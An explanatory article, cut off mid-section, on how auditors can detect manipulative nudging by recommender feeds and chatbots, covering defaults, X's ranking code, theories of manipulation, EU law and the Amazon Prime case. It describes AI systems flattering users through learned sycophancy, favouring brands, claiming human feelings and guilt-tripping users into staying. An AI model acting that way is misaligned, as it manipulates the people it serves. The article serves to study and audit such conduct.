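# Detecting Manipulative Nudging in Recommender and Persuasive AI Systems

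## How recommenders and conversational AI influence choices

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a person, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video to watch, or the hotels at the top of a booking page. Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, answer questions and give advice in ordinary language. Both can shift what people pick, buy or believe without removing any options. Much of this influence is useful, since nobody can read every post or compare every hotel. Some of it is manipulative, roughly meaning that it bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it, though scholars dispute exactly what counts as manipulation. Detecting manipulative nudging means finding this kind of influence in systems people already use and distinguishing it from ordinary help.

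### Nudges and defaults

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the word "nudge" with their 2008 book *Nudge*. They also coined "choice architecture" for the way options are presented to a person making a decision, including their number, order and description, and what happens if the person does nothing. A nudge is a change in that presentation that predictably alters choices without removing options or greatly changing their cost. Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because it removes an option.

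The clearest example is a default, the option a person gets by doing nothing. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that changed how its staff joined the 401(k), an employer-run retirement savings plan. Before April 1998, employees had to sign up. After that, the company enrolled new hires automatically at 3% of pay, and they could opt out or choose another rate. At 3 to 15 months of service, 86% of employees hired under automatic enrollment were in the plan, compared with 37% of those hired the year before. The employer's matching contribution had not changed.

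The default was meant to raise saving, but it also lowered it for some employees. About three-quarters of the participants hired under automatic enrolment stayed at 3%, a rate that only around a tenth of earlier participants had chosen. Madrian and Shea estimated that about 12% of the new hires would have joined anyway at a different rate, usually a higher one, but stayed at 3% because it was the default.

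Large initial effects do not always last, either. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases, or both. Projections from employees' first year suggested that they would save an extra 2.6% of income. The gain shrank to 0.6% after accounting for people who left and cashed out, and for employees outside the scheme who raised their own contributions over time. The evidence for nudges in general is weaker still. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a large pool of studies, corrected for journals' preference for positive results, and found no evidence of an effect on average. That average is a poor guide to any one technique because it covers many different ones, and it hardly explains away a gap between 37% and 86%.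 Still, an auditor who has found a nudge on a screen has not yet shown that it changes anyone's behaviour.

### How a recommender fills a feed

Recommenders are choice architecture that software rebuilds for each person at each visit. X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published large parts of the code behind its "For You" feed in several releases since 2023.

When a user opens the feed, the system first gathers candidate posts. According to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), the 2025 code collects about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has engaged with before. The system excludes all other posts before ranking begins.

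A model then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. The model that X (2026) describes uses the user's recent likes, replies and shares to estimate the probability of fifteen actions for every post. Most are forms of engagement, meaning measurable activity such as liking, replying, reposting, watching or lingering. Four are negative, such as blocking the author or reporting the post.

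Next the system turns the predictions into one number. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$S = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$, and $w_k$ is how much that action counts. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from the weights, which reflect the platform's judgement of what a reply or a like is worth.

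A hypothetical example shows how that judgement can change a ranking. Suppose the model gives a pleasant post a 30% chance of a like, a 3% chance of a repost and a 1% chance of a reply. It gives a quarrelsome post 4%, 1% and 3%. X's 2023 weights were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply, so the pleasant post scores 0.315 and the quarrelsome one 0.435. Li and Gao report that X published a reply weight of 5 in August 2026. If the other two weights stay the same, the scores become 0.23 and 0.18, and the pleasant post now ranks first, even though the posts and the user have not changed.

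After scoring, the system removes posts it classes as spam or gore, lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear too often, and marks down posts from accounts the user does not follow. With the default settings in the 2025 code, a reply from such an account keeps 56% of its score. The system then sorts the remaining posts and inserts advertisements, account suggestions and other modules.

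Finally, the system records what the user did. The latest likes and replies go straight into the next round of predictions, so the feed can shift within a session. More slowly, engineers use the accumulated logs of many users to train the next version of the model. X reports that it has removed every hand-written feature and most rules of thumb from its system, and that the model learns relevance from engagement alone. Even if such a system promoted angry posts, an auditor would probably find no instruction to do so in the code, because the tendency would be in the model's learned weights.

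Platforms can steer users at several points in this process. One is the objective, the list of actions and their weights, which outsiders often cannot see. Bekavac and Mayer found thirty ranking weights in the 2025 release, all set to zero, with the working values held elsewhere. Another is placement, since an item in a fixed slot does not need a high score to appear there. The interface around the feed can also steer users through autoplay, notification badges, or the choice of which tab opens first. EU law requires the largest platforms to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling the user. The 401(k) figures give some idea of how much use of that option might depend on whether people have to look for it.

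### How a chatbot steers

A chatbot selects options much as a recommender does when it ranks a feed, but presents them in prose. If a user asks for a hotel in Lisbon, the chatbot might name three out of hundreds of suitable ones. For most purposes, the user is then choosing among those three, and can't see the next option as someone scrolling a results page could.

Lists that users never see can affect what a system leaves out. Bekavac and Mayer describe such a list in Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. In September 2026, someone posted files from the agent's working environment online. They included a "safety blocklist" of web addresses that the agent could not open, including the sites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press. The reason may be mundane, such as a licensing dispute. But a user who asked Muse about the news would have had no way of knowing that these outlets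 were missing, and the label would have misled anyone who did find the list.

Systems can also influence choices through framing, the choice of which facts to present and how to word them. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, tested this with 529 people choosing instant coffee or hotels. A recommender matched products to each person's stated preferences, and a large language model, the technology behind modern chatbots, wrote a short explanation for each product. Some participants read explanations that covered only their preferences, and others also read plain facts about sustainability. The remaining groups read the same facts, either framed persuasively or presented with a mention of what other people tend to choose.

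Plain facts had essentially no effect on choices. Sustainable options made up 69% of selections with the framing and 67% with the appeal to other people's behaviour, both significantly higher than in the preference-only group. Participants rated the system better when it gave them plain facts, even though these did not change their choices, so how people feel about an explanation is weak evidence of whether it influenced them. These were written explanations beside recommended products rather than live conversations, but a chatbot controls the same wording and can continue after its first answer.

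A chatbot can also adapt its arguments to each user. Its replies depend on everything said so far in the conversation and, in some products, on notes saved from earlier ones. If someone planning a trip to Lisbon mentions an anniversary, the next message may emphasize romance and a sea view. If they worry about money, it may start with a discount. A good travel agent does the same. But because each user may see a different argument, auditors have no single page to inspect.

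The business that runs a chatbot also influences users' choices. A company that builds a product on someone else's model, usually called the operator, writes standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that users normally do not see. The operator may use them to set a polite tone, keep the conversation on travel, or have the model mention partner hotels first.

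Developers also train chatbots on user feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings or choices between two draft replies, to make the kinds of replies people prefer more likely. People tend to like being agreed with, so this training can teach sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) as well as helpfulness.

### Where the steering comes from

The same kind of influence can come from deliberate design, commercial instruction, or behaviour that a system has learned without anyone intending it, and it helps to distinguish these origins.

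In the familiar case, influence is designed deliberately. The employer in the 401(k) study chose a default, and the researchers who tested the coffee explanations took their wording from the literature on persuasion. In such cases someone wanted a particular change in behaviour, and design documents, internal experiments or the interface itself usually contain evidence of that intent.

Commercial instruction steers users to benefit a third party or the company's own sales. X, which sells its blue checkmark by subscription, had an unusually clear example in its 2023 code. Bekavac and Mayer found that the code multiplied subscribing authors' scores by four for viewers who followed them and by two for everyone else. Those multipliers no longer run in the 2025 version. The ranking model still receives an author's subscription status as an input, but the release doesn't show how much it counts,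 so outsiders can no longer read the effect from the code and would have to test for it.

Learned behaviour is the hardest to trace because nobody may have chosen it. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users who filled in a standard questionnaire about their personal values. The researchers compared posts in each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds, and found that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with the user's values than posts that matched them. Their explanation is that people engage more with what they disagree with, and a system that ranks by engagement counts annoyance as interest. This could happen without anyone at X intending it. According to 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the feed also showed more of these posts to people who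 called themselves Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear.

The boundaries between these origins shift. A company may discover that its ranking shows people things they resent but leave the weights unchanged because of the revenue, after which it is hard to call the effect unintended.

### What a log leaves out

To say that a system influenced a user's choice, one has to know what the same user would have chosen without the influence. Platforms keep enormous records of behaviour, but access to them is not enough to detect influence, because they show only what users chose. If $Y_1$ is a person's choice with the influence present and $Y_0$ the choice without it, the effect is the difference between the two, and only one of them happens for any one person on any one occasion.

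Researchers therefore need a baseline to stand in for the choice people would have made without the influence. The 401(k) study compared its 86% with the 37% among people hired a year earlier, a comparison that holds only so far as the two groups were otherwise alike. Halimeh and colleagues assigned participants to explanations at random, which makes the groups alike on average. Li and Gao studied how individual parts of X's algorithm affect the spread of misinformation. They had no access to the company's logs and could not observe what would have happened under different rules, so they built a simulation of the feed. Their results are reliable only to the extent that the simulation resembles the real feed.

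Choosing a baseline is partly a matter of judgement because no arrangement is neutral. Posts have to appear in some order, and a chatbot has to name some hotel first. The "For You" feed pushes people towards posts they object to when compared with the "Following" feed, but many users will have found the accounts they follow through earlier recommendations. A person's past behaviour has the same problem as a baseline, since every click in the log was a response to something the system had selected.

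## Deciding what counts as manipulative

No arrangement of options is neutral, so showing that a system influenced someone does not prove that it manipulated them. Some researchers have suggested counting all intentional influence as manipulation, which would be easy to apply. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) object in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that this rule would also cover software that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn, since its purpose is to change what pupils believe.

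Everyday usage is little help in defining manipulation, because people apply the word to tactics that have little in common. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists ten of them, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging and threats to withdraw a friendship. Subliminal advertising, if it worked, would bypass a person's reasoning, but nagging does not, because the target hears every word. Exaggeration is a kind of trickery, while sulking until a friend gives in is closer to pressure. Philosophers have based definitions on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure, but each definition misses cases that the others cover. Some, such as Shlomo Cohen, now hold that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions and shades gradually into other kinds of influence.

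An auditor can make progress without settling what counts as manipulative. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem. In practice, this means splitting manipulation into parts that leave different kinds of evidence.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues sort the existing definitions along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

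A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would raise the score it receives in training. Researchers can look for this incentive in the objective, the training data and the length of time over which the system adds up its rewards. A feed that ranks by predicted replies has an incentive to show whatever people reply to. If it optimises over months, it may also gain from making its users more predictable or more attached, which no single recommendation could achieve. Researchers can map these incentives in a causal influence diagram, a graph of what the system can affect and how those effects change its score. But a system may lack the data or ability to act on an incentive. It can also manipulate without one. For example, a chatbot may reproduce a guilt trip it learned from novels, even though its objective doesn't favour them.

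Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when it behaves as if it were planning how its action will affect some objective. They do not attribute a mind to the system or excuse its designers. One way to test for intent is to change how people respond and see whether the system adapts. Suppose an app sends most of its notifications in the evening, when simulated users tend to come back. If the experimenter makes the simulated users respond in the morning instead, and the notifications move to the morning after retraining, the system is tracking its effect on people and not just following a timetable.

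A good tutoring program would also pass that test, which detects intent to influence but not intent to do wrong. Stricter definitions require that the system foresaw the result, but nobody can reliably determine whether a large language model did. Ignoring intent altogether would treat a harmful message that a system tried once at random the same as an established pattern. Intent is easier to establish for the company, because its experiment reports show what staff knew and when they chose to keep a feature anyway.

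Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking users to predict what the system will show them, and why, measures their understanding better than asking them outright about its influence, because users are often wrong about how software works and a question like "Did this app change your behaviour?" encourages them to say yes. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, relay a useful division of unawareness into three kinds. A person may not notice the attempt to influence them, may not know how the influence works, or may not realise how it affected their decision. Someone browsing a shop's website knows that the shop wants a sale, but probably doesn't know that it lists an expensive item first to make the others look cheap, and may never notice having spent more. Covertness alone can't make a system manipulative,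 because hardly anyone understands how a feed works and every feed would then qualify.

Harm usually means that a person is worse off than they would have been if the system had not acted. The person's own starting point is a poor baseline, because people change anyway and many changes are good, as when a news recommender keeps somebody informed. Carroll and colleagues discuss estimating "natural shifts", which are how a user's preferences would have changed with no recommender. But "no recommender" could mean posts in chronological order, posts in random order, a competitor's product or no platform at all. And if the natural shift would have made users more partisan, someone still has to decide whether a system that prevented it harmed them. Even clear harm doesn't establish manipulation, since a chatbot can recommend a bad hotel by mistake.

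No single axis settles whether a system is manipulative, so definitions combine them. Franklin and colleagues start from a definition under which a system is manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. Most of the argument is about the word "covertly".

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

The most influential account in digital ethics, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning intentionally and covertly steering someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how they decide. An influence is hidden if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so by trying to work out what was affecting them. This separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which usually happen in the open. It also explains why people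 who discover that they have been manipulated feel played.

Guilt trips suggest that manipulation need not be hidden. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows an example from Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York. She feels guilty and cancels the trip, though she may know exactly what he is doing. In Klenk's online version, Zaire, a marketing expert who has no plans for children, starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why they have appeared and how the targeting works, and she tries to ignore them, but she begins to have doubts.

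Susser and colleagues anticipate the first kind of case. They suspect that most open guilt trips are covert attempts that failed, and argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other consideration. That seems right for a buyer who has spotted a salesman's trick and now discounts it, but wrong for Zaire, who can describe the technique in detail and is moved by it anyway. Whether people can discount an influence they know about is an empirical question, and the answer will surely differ between techniques.

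Klenk's second argument matters more for auditors. If manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it. A message sent to a million people would then manipulate only the inattentive ones, and the natural remedy would be to train users to be more alert rather than to change the product. Susser and colleagues can partly avoid this problem, since they treat attempted concealment as the central feature and require unawareness only for the attempt to succeed. An auditor could then examine the design without surveying every user. But their account still doesn't cover companies that make no attempt to hide what they are doing.

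Klenk's own proposal shifts the focus to the influencer. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and picks a method that will achieve this, without caring whether it shows the person any reasons for it. Klenk first called this careless influence but now speaks of indifference, explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "careless" suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan carefully.

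Klenk's account fits systems that rank by engagement rather well. X's scoring formula, for instance, has no term for whether a post gives the reader a good reason to do anything. The account's drawback is its breadth. Klenk accepts that parents and well-meaning designers of defaults often manipulate in this sense, and does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. An auditor who adopted the account would classify nearly every engagement-ranked feed as manipulative and would still have to work out which ones matter.

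Noggle's own theory narrows manipulation to influence that works by getting people to make a mistake, which may be a false belief, an emotion out of proportion to the situation, or giving in against their own better judgement. The last of these is supposed to cover nagging and other open pressure, though critics doubt that pressure always works that way. Even so, an auditor can ask what mistake a user would have to make for a suspicious feature to work. Under this theory, concealment is strong evidence of manipulation, but a system that conceals nothing may still be manipulative.

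### When a nudge manipulates

Nudges raise the problem in its mildest form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that deliberately choosing an arrangement of options can be manipulative even when some arrangement is unavoidable, which defenders of nudges often deny. In its example, Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers in a crowded subway car, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

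Sunstein (2025) takes a middle position in *Defining Manipulation*, where he broadly defines manipulation as influence that fails to respect people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. He concedes that this definition is a little too broad, since it also covers talking down to people, and that it misses some cases. The account is useful mostly for its examples.

Sunstein accepts a default if it is not hidden and opting out is easy. Automatic enrolment in a retirement plan would normally meet this standard, however large its effect. Default terms in online car rental, such as costly roadside assistance that few renters need, may not meet it if they are hard to see or change. Sunstein is also uneasy about social media platforms whose default feeds keep users online with material that many would reject on reflection.

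Sunstein treats wording similarly. Telling people truthfully what most others do is not manipulative, so the hotel and coffee explanations that mentioned other people's choices would not be manipulative if their claims were true. Warning that a risk will triple, when it will rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, is mildly manipulative. Whether loss framing is manipulative depends on context. Sunstein sees little wrong with a government telling households how much money they lose by wasting energy, but he objects to banks that urged customers not to "lose" an expensive overdraft service.

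Other scholars classify nudges differently. Susser and colleagues think that putting fruit at eye level is plausibly manipulative, because it works outside awareness and relies on a bias, but that a nutrition label is not. They add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified. The disagreement is limited, since both sides would want to know much the same facts: whether the screen states the default, how many steps it takes to change it, whether the change lasts, and whether the claims are true.

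### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Manipulation can damage how a person decides, and it can leave them worse off. Susser and colleagues recognize the harm to people's economic interests but regard the harm to their autonomy, their capacity to make their own choices for their own reasons, as deeper. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, objects that manipulation disregards people's agency and displaces the choices of those whose lives are at stake.

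The two harms can occur separately. In one of Noggle's examples, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. She is better off, but helping her without manipulation would have been preferable. The 401(k) default, by contrast, was no secret and employees could opt out, but it led some of them to save less than they would otherwise have chosen to.

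An investigator needs separate evidence about the outcome and the process. Changes in users' money, time and health, measured against a baseline, are evidence about the outcome. To assess the process, the investigator needs to know what users understood, which weakness the design relied on, and whether users stand by the choice once someone has explained the influence to them.

Loss of autonomy is also harder to show than the word "manipulation" suggests. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who alleges a loss of autonomy has to test for it. An auditor who finds a manipulative cue would do better to report a specific finding, for example that most users could not say how to turn the feature off.

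Carroll and colleagues suggest judging influence by users' own standards. A platform could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, then ask afterwards whether they approve of how things went. This avoids only some of the argument about what is good for users, because the platform may profit from ignoring their first answer, and its influence may have shaped their second.

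### What European law requires an investigator to prove

The EU's AI Act bans two kinds of manipulative AI. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission issued guidelines on them two days later, but its *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding, with authoritative interpretation left to the EU's Court of Justice.

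Article 5(1)(a) deals with techniques. The guidelines split it into conditions that must all hold, as Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains, so a case fails if one is missing. In substance, an investigator has to show that:

1. Someone placed an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it. A ranking model that learns from data should qualify, but a fixed paper form does not.
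2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. This calls for an identified technique and examples of it, beyond a general finding that users changed.
3. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. People take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken. This is the baseline problem again, and a randomised comparison is the most convincing answer to it.
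5. The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, whether to those people or to others.

The word "purposefully" in the second condition suggests that an investigator must prove intent, in which case the ban would not cover most learned behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the ban as applying even where nobody intended to manipulate. The phrase "or the effect" in the final text, which Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes, supports that reading, though a company would probably contest it.

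Harm is likely to be the hardest condition to meet. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) accepts that the Act covers significant harm that builds up over time, but doubts that it will prevent the harm done by months of seemingly trivial exchanges with a chatbot. Writing about Parliament's 2023 draft, Franklin and colleagues noted that the ban concerns behaviour, so it may not cover a system that changes what people want without immediately affecting what they do. The final text still refers to behaviour.

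Under Article 5(1)(b), the investigator has to show that the system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, that its objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially, and that significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The investigator does not have to show that the system uses a particular technique. Parliament's draft also covered known or predicted personality traits, but the final text does not. A system that targets impulsive people would therefore have to fall under Article 5(1)(a) or exploit one of the listed vulnerabilities to be banned.

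Such high thresholds are partly deliberate. *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (Sunstein, 2025) advises lawmakers to begin with the most egregious practices, because a general legal right would risk being vague and too broad.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act has a lower threshold, requiring no proof of intent or significant harm. It forbids online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article mentions three practices on which the Commission may issue guidance: giving some choices more prominence, repeatedly asking people to reconsider a choice they have made, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

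Article 25 applies only to platforms that store users' information and disseminate it to the public, so it may not cover a stand-alone chatbot. It also exempts small companies and excludes practices already covered by EU data protection law or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the main EU law on how businesses treat consumers. An investigator must therefore check that neither of those laws covers a practice before relying on Article 25. Many dark patterns in shopping and consent screens fall under those laws instead.

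The planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to address dark patterns and addictive design in consumer products more directly. The Commission held a public consultation on it in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for late 2026. It is not yet law, so it gives investigators no test to apply.

### Three hard cases

The first case is a country that registers every adult as an organ donor unless they opt out. Carroll and colleagues mention donor defaults as a possible case of beneficial manipulation, though they reverse the terms, since the opt-out system is the one that raises registrations. The government has an obvious aim and usually announces it. But the default works largely through inertia, and some people who would have refused will never get round to it. On Sunstein's test, the policy is acceptable if the authorities publicise it and refusal takes a minute. On Klenk's, it may still be manipulative,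 since inertia gives nobody a reason to donate. One useful check would be to make everyone tick yes or no on a form. If about as many people agree as under the opt-out rule, the default is probably not overriding many wishes. Neither EU provision applies to a paper register. The policy is best seen as a nudge whose legitimacy depends on how easy the opt-out is to find and use.

Autoplay on a video service is also a default, but the company gains from each extra minute. The next episode starts after a short, visible countdown, so the attempt to keep people watching is open. Its cumulative effect over an evening is much less obvious, and the weakness it exploits is probably limited self-control. The best evidence would come from asking users in advance how much they want to watch, then randomly assigning autoplay to some of them. If autoplay mainly saves people from reaching for the remote,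 viewing should stay close to what they said they wanted. If they watch an hour more than they wanted and regret it, and the off switch is buried in a menu or resets itself, there is a strong case that autoplay is manipulative.

The legal case would be harder to make. A countdown timer is not an AI technique, although the system that picks the next video may use AI, and an hour of lost sleep may not amount to significant harm. Article 25 seems more likely to apply if the service is an online platform. A subscription service that shows only its own films probably isn't one, so the case would have to rest on consumer law.

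An advertisement can still work when it is labelled. People can tell from the word "Sponsored" that someone is trying to influence them, but most will not learn from it why they in particular are seeing the advertisement, or what it does to them. Susser and colleagues describe a 2017 newspaper report, based on internal Facebook documents, that the company could detect when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook said that it had never used this to target advertising. If an advertiser did use such information, a label would leave the most important part of the influence hidden.

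But an advertisement can succeed because the product is good and the buyer needs it, so its success is not evidence of manipulation without some sign that it relies on a mistake or weakness. An auditor could show the same advertisement to people chosen at random and to people chosen for an inferred vulnerability, and tell some people in each group why they were chosen. Hidden exploitation would be more likely if the advertisement had a much larger effect on the vulnerable group, but less so on those who were told. If the explanation makes no difference, as with Zaire, the auditor can't object on the hidden-influence account and has to argue from the weakness itself. Under the AI Act, advertisements for high-interest loans aimed at people in financial distress would be a far stronger case than those for baby clothes, because both the vulnerability and the likely harm are easier to establish.

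### A checklist to complete before collecting data

Sunstein recommends a set of questions from Barnhill, which he considers easier to answer than whether something "is" manipulation. The questions are whether an influence is hidden, exploits weaknesses, subverts self-control, fails to engage reflection where the situation calls for it, provokes unsuitable emotions or undermines practical reasoning. The version below adds what an audit needs. Writing down the answers before the audit makes it harder to choose a definition later that fits the results.

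1. Which exact feature is under suspicion (a screen, a ranking rule, a kind of message), and who encounters it?
2. What is the baseline, and why is it a fair stand-in for what users would have chosen?
3. Who gains if the influence works? Does the system's objective reward it, and over what period?
4. What would show that the company intended the effect, or knew of it and carried on?
5. Do users know about the attempt? Do they know how it works, and what it does to their choices? Record the three answers separately.
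6. What mistake or weakness does the influence rely on, and would it still work on someone who had the facts and time to think?
7. How many steps does it take to refuse or reverse the choice, and does the system respect that decision later?
8. What harm to the process is likely, and what harm to the outcome? By whose standards, and to which users?
9. Which legal provision might apply, and which of its elements has no evidence yet?
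10. What result would lead the auditor to conclude that the feature is not manipulative?

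## Kinds of manipulative nudging found in real systems

The checklist starts from a specific feature, and most features worth suspecting fall into about ten familiar kinds, which the table groups by where the steering occurs. Several are dark patterns, meaning interface or conversational designs that steer users against their interests, a term the designer Harry Brignull coined in 2010. Others, such as autoplay, are ordinary conveniences that cause problems only for some users or in some amounts.

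| Where | Kind | How it steers | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Obstructed cancellation | Leaving takes more effort than joining | Clicks and screens needed to join and to leave |
| Interface | Preselection | The costlier option applies unless the user changes it | The state of every option when the page loads |
| Interface | False urgency | An invented deadline or shortage discourages comparison | What happens when the timer reaches zero |
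| Interface | Infinite scroll and autoplay | Nothing prompts the user to stop | Steps to switch the feature off, and whether the setting lasts |
| Ranking | Paid or own-brand placement | Users mistake a commercial position for a judgement of quality | Order of results beside price, rating and seller |
| Ranking | Engagement ahead of stated wishes | The feed follows what users react to, whatever they ask for | What appears after a user asks to see less of something |
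| Conversation | Sycophancy | Agreement makes users surer of what they already thought | Whether the advice changes with the user's stated opinion |
| Conversation | Brand bias | The assistant favours some products or interests | How often each brand appears in answers to the same question |
| Conversation | Claims of human feeling | Users extend the trust and sense of duty they would owe a person | Statements of emotion, memory or lived experience |
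| Conversation | Pressure to stay | Guilt or curiosity keeps a departing user talking | The reply to a clear goodbye |

Showing that one of these nudges changes what people do requires a baseline, not just evidence that the nudge is there. Comparisons inside a live product are the most convincing because users have their own money and habits at stake. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause better, but researchers often write the manipulation themselves, so the results show what a pattern can do, not what any company's product does.

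### Getting into Amazon Prime, and getting out

The best-documented interface case concerns Amazon Prime, a membership that bundles fast delivery with video streaming and cost $139 a year when the case began. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that it enrolled people without their consent and obstructed those who tried to leave. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) describes the enrollment and cancellation processes screen by screen.

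During checkout, shoppers reached a page they could not skip. A large orange button offered free two-day shipping, and clicking it started a Prime trial that would renew automatically at full price. To refuse, shoppers had to find a less conspicuous link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". Designers call this wording confirmshaming because it makes refusal sound foolish. One version of the phone checkout also used preselection, loading the shipping page with free same-day delivery through Prime already chosen. The price and renewal terms appeared in small print below the buttons. Anyone who clicked the trial button became a member, even if they abandoned the purchase.

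Customers could join Amazon Prime in one or two clicks, but cancelling took at least six on a computer, over four pages with fifteen options, and at least eight on a phone. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. The button marked "End Membership" only started the process, and most of the buttons after it exited without cancelling. An internal Amazon working group found that some people left partway through, believing they had already cancelled.

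Any outsider with an account could have counted those clicks. The FTC could also demand documents, and these included records of Amazon's experiments with clearer designs. In 2018 staff tested three changes on a small segment of American customers: a button that mentioned the free trial, a plain "No Thanks", and a price outside the small print. In September 2020 they made similar changes to the US sign-up page. The FTC alleges that subscriptions fell every time Amazon made enrolment clearer, and that executives had the changes undone every time.

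This evidence is strong because it comes from real customers' purchases, but it has two weaknesses. The public version of the complaint redacts the size of each fall in sign-ups. A fall also doesn't prove that every lost member would have joined out of confusion, because a plain button may also be a weaker advertisement. Other records help with the second problem. Amazon surveyed people who cancelled, and some chose "I did not mean to sign up" as their reason. It also counted the people who began to cancel, gave up, and then used no Prime service for the next thirty days. An auditor with access to company data should ask for that count, because people who stay but use nothing probably weren't persuaded that Prime was worth keeping.

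The documents also include a 2020 memo in which Prime staff pointed out that the team had been judging new designs against the existing sign-up page, whose totals included people who had joined by accident. An honest page will nearly always look like a failure against that baseline. Product teams that run A/B tests (randomised comparisons of two versions of a live product) can make the same mistake without intending to deceive anyone.

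Much of this remains allegation, but a federal judge ruled in September 2025 that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act by collecting billing details before fully disclosing the terms (KnowTechie, 2025). The company settled the rest of the case later that month, two days after opening arguments. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) notes that neither Amazon nor the executives admitted guilt.

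The settlement consists of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It also requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime and to let customers cancel by the same method they used to sign up. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people, but this is a count for compensation, not a measured effect of the design. By September 2026 Amazon had refunded more than $845 million, and payments will continue until April 2027 under a revised order that raises the maximum refund from $51 to $200 a person. The FTC limits refunds to customers who used no more than 20 Prime benefits in any 12-month period after enrolling. Like Amazon's analysts, it treats low use as a sign that a customer never wanted the membership.

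Published effect sizes have to come from experiments. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered American adults a fictitious data protection plan. About 11% accepted it when the screen gave them a plain choice, 26% with mild dark patterns and 42% with aggressive ones. The comparison is clean, and the plain screen is a much better baseline than Amazon's old sign-up page. But the participants were not in the middle of buying something they needed, so the percentages would not apply to a checkout.

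Click counts also depend on which route the auditor tests. In a 2025 lawsuit over Uber's subscription service, the FTC alleged that cancelling could take as many as 23 screens and 32 actions. Uber replied that most cancellations took 20 seconds or less. Both claims could be true if the FTC counted the longest route and Uber timed the usual one. An auditor should record which route each test followed and, where possible, how many users take it.

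### Invented deadlines

False urgency is simpler to establish, because a claim about time or stock is either true or false. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority objected that countdown timers and messages such as "Running out!" on Wowcher, a discount website, gave shoppers a false impression of urgency. It also objected to pre-ticked boxes that enrolled customers in a paid "VIP" scheme unless they unticked them. Wowcher promised to stop both practices, and about 870,000 customers were due refunds totalling over £4 million.

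The obvious test is to let the timer run out and check whether the offer is still available. Researchers have written web crawlers that look for such patterns on thousands of shopping sites. A true deadline can hurry people just as much, so the investigator has to show that the claim is false. The Wowcher case is good evidence that the practice existed in a live product, but we can learn little from it about how many shoppers would have bought something else, or nothing, with more time to think.

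### A feed with no stopping point

Infinite scroll loads new items before the user reaches the end of a page. Like autoplay, it removes the small pauses when someone might decide to do something else, though it involves no false claims or hidden prices.

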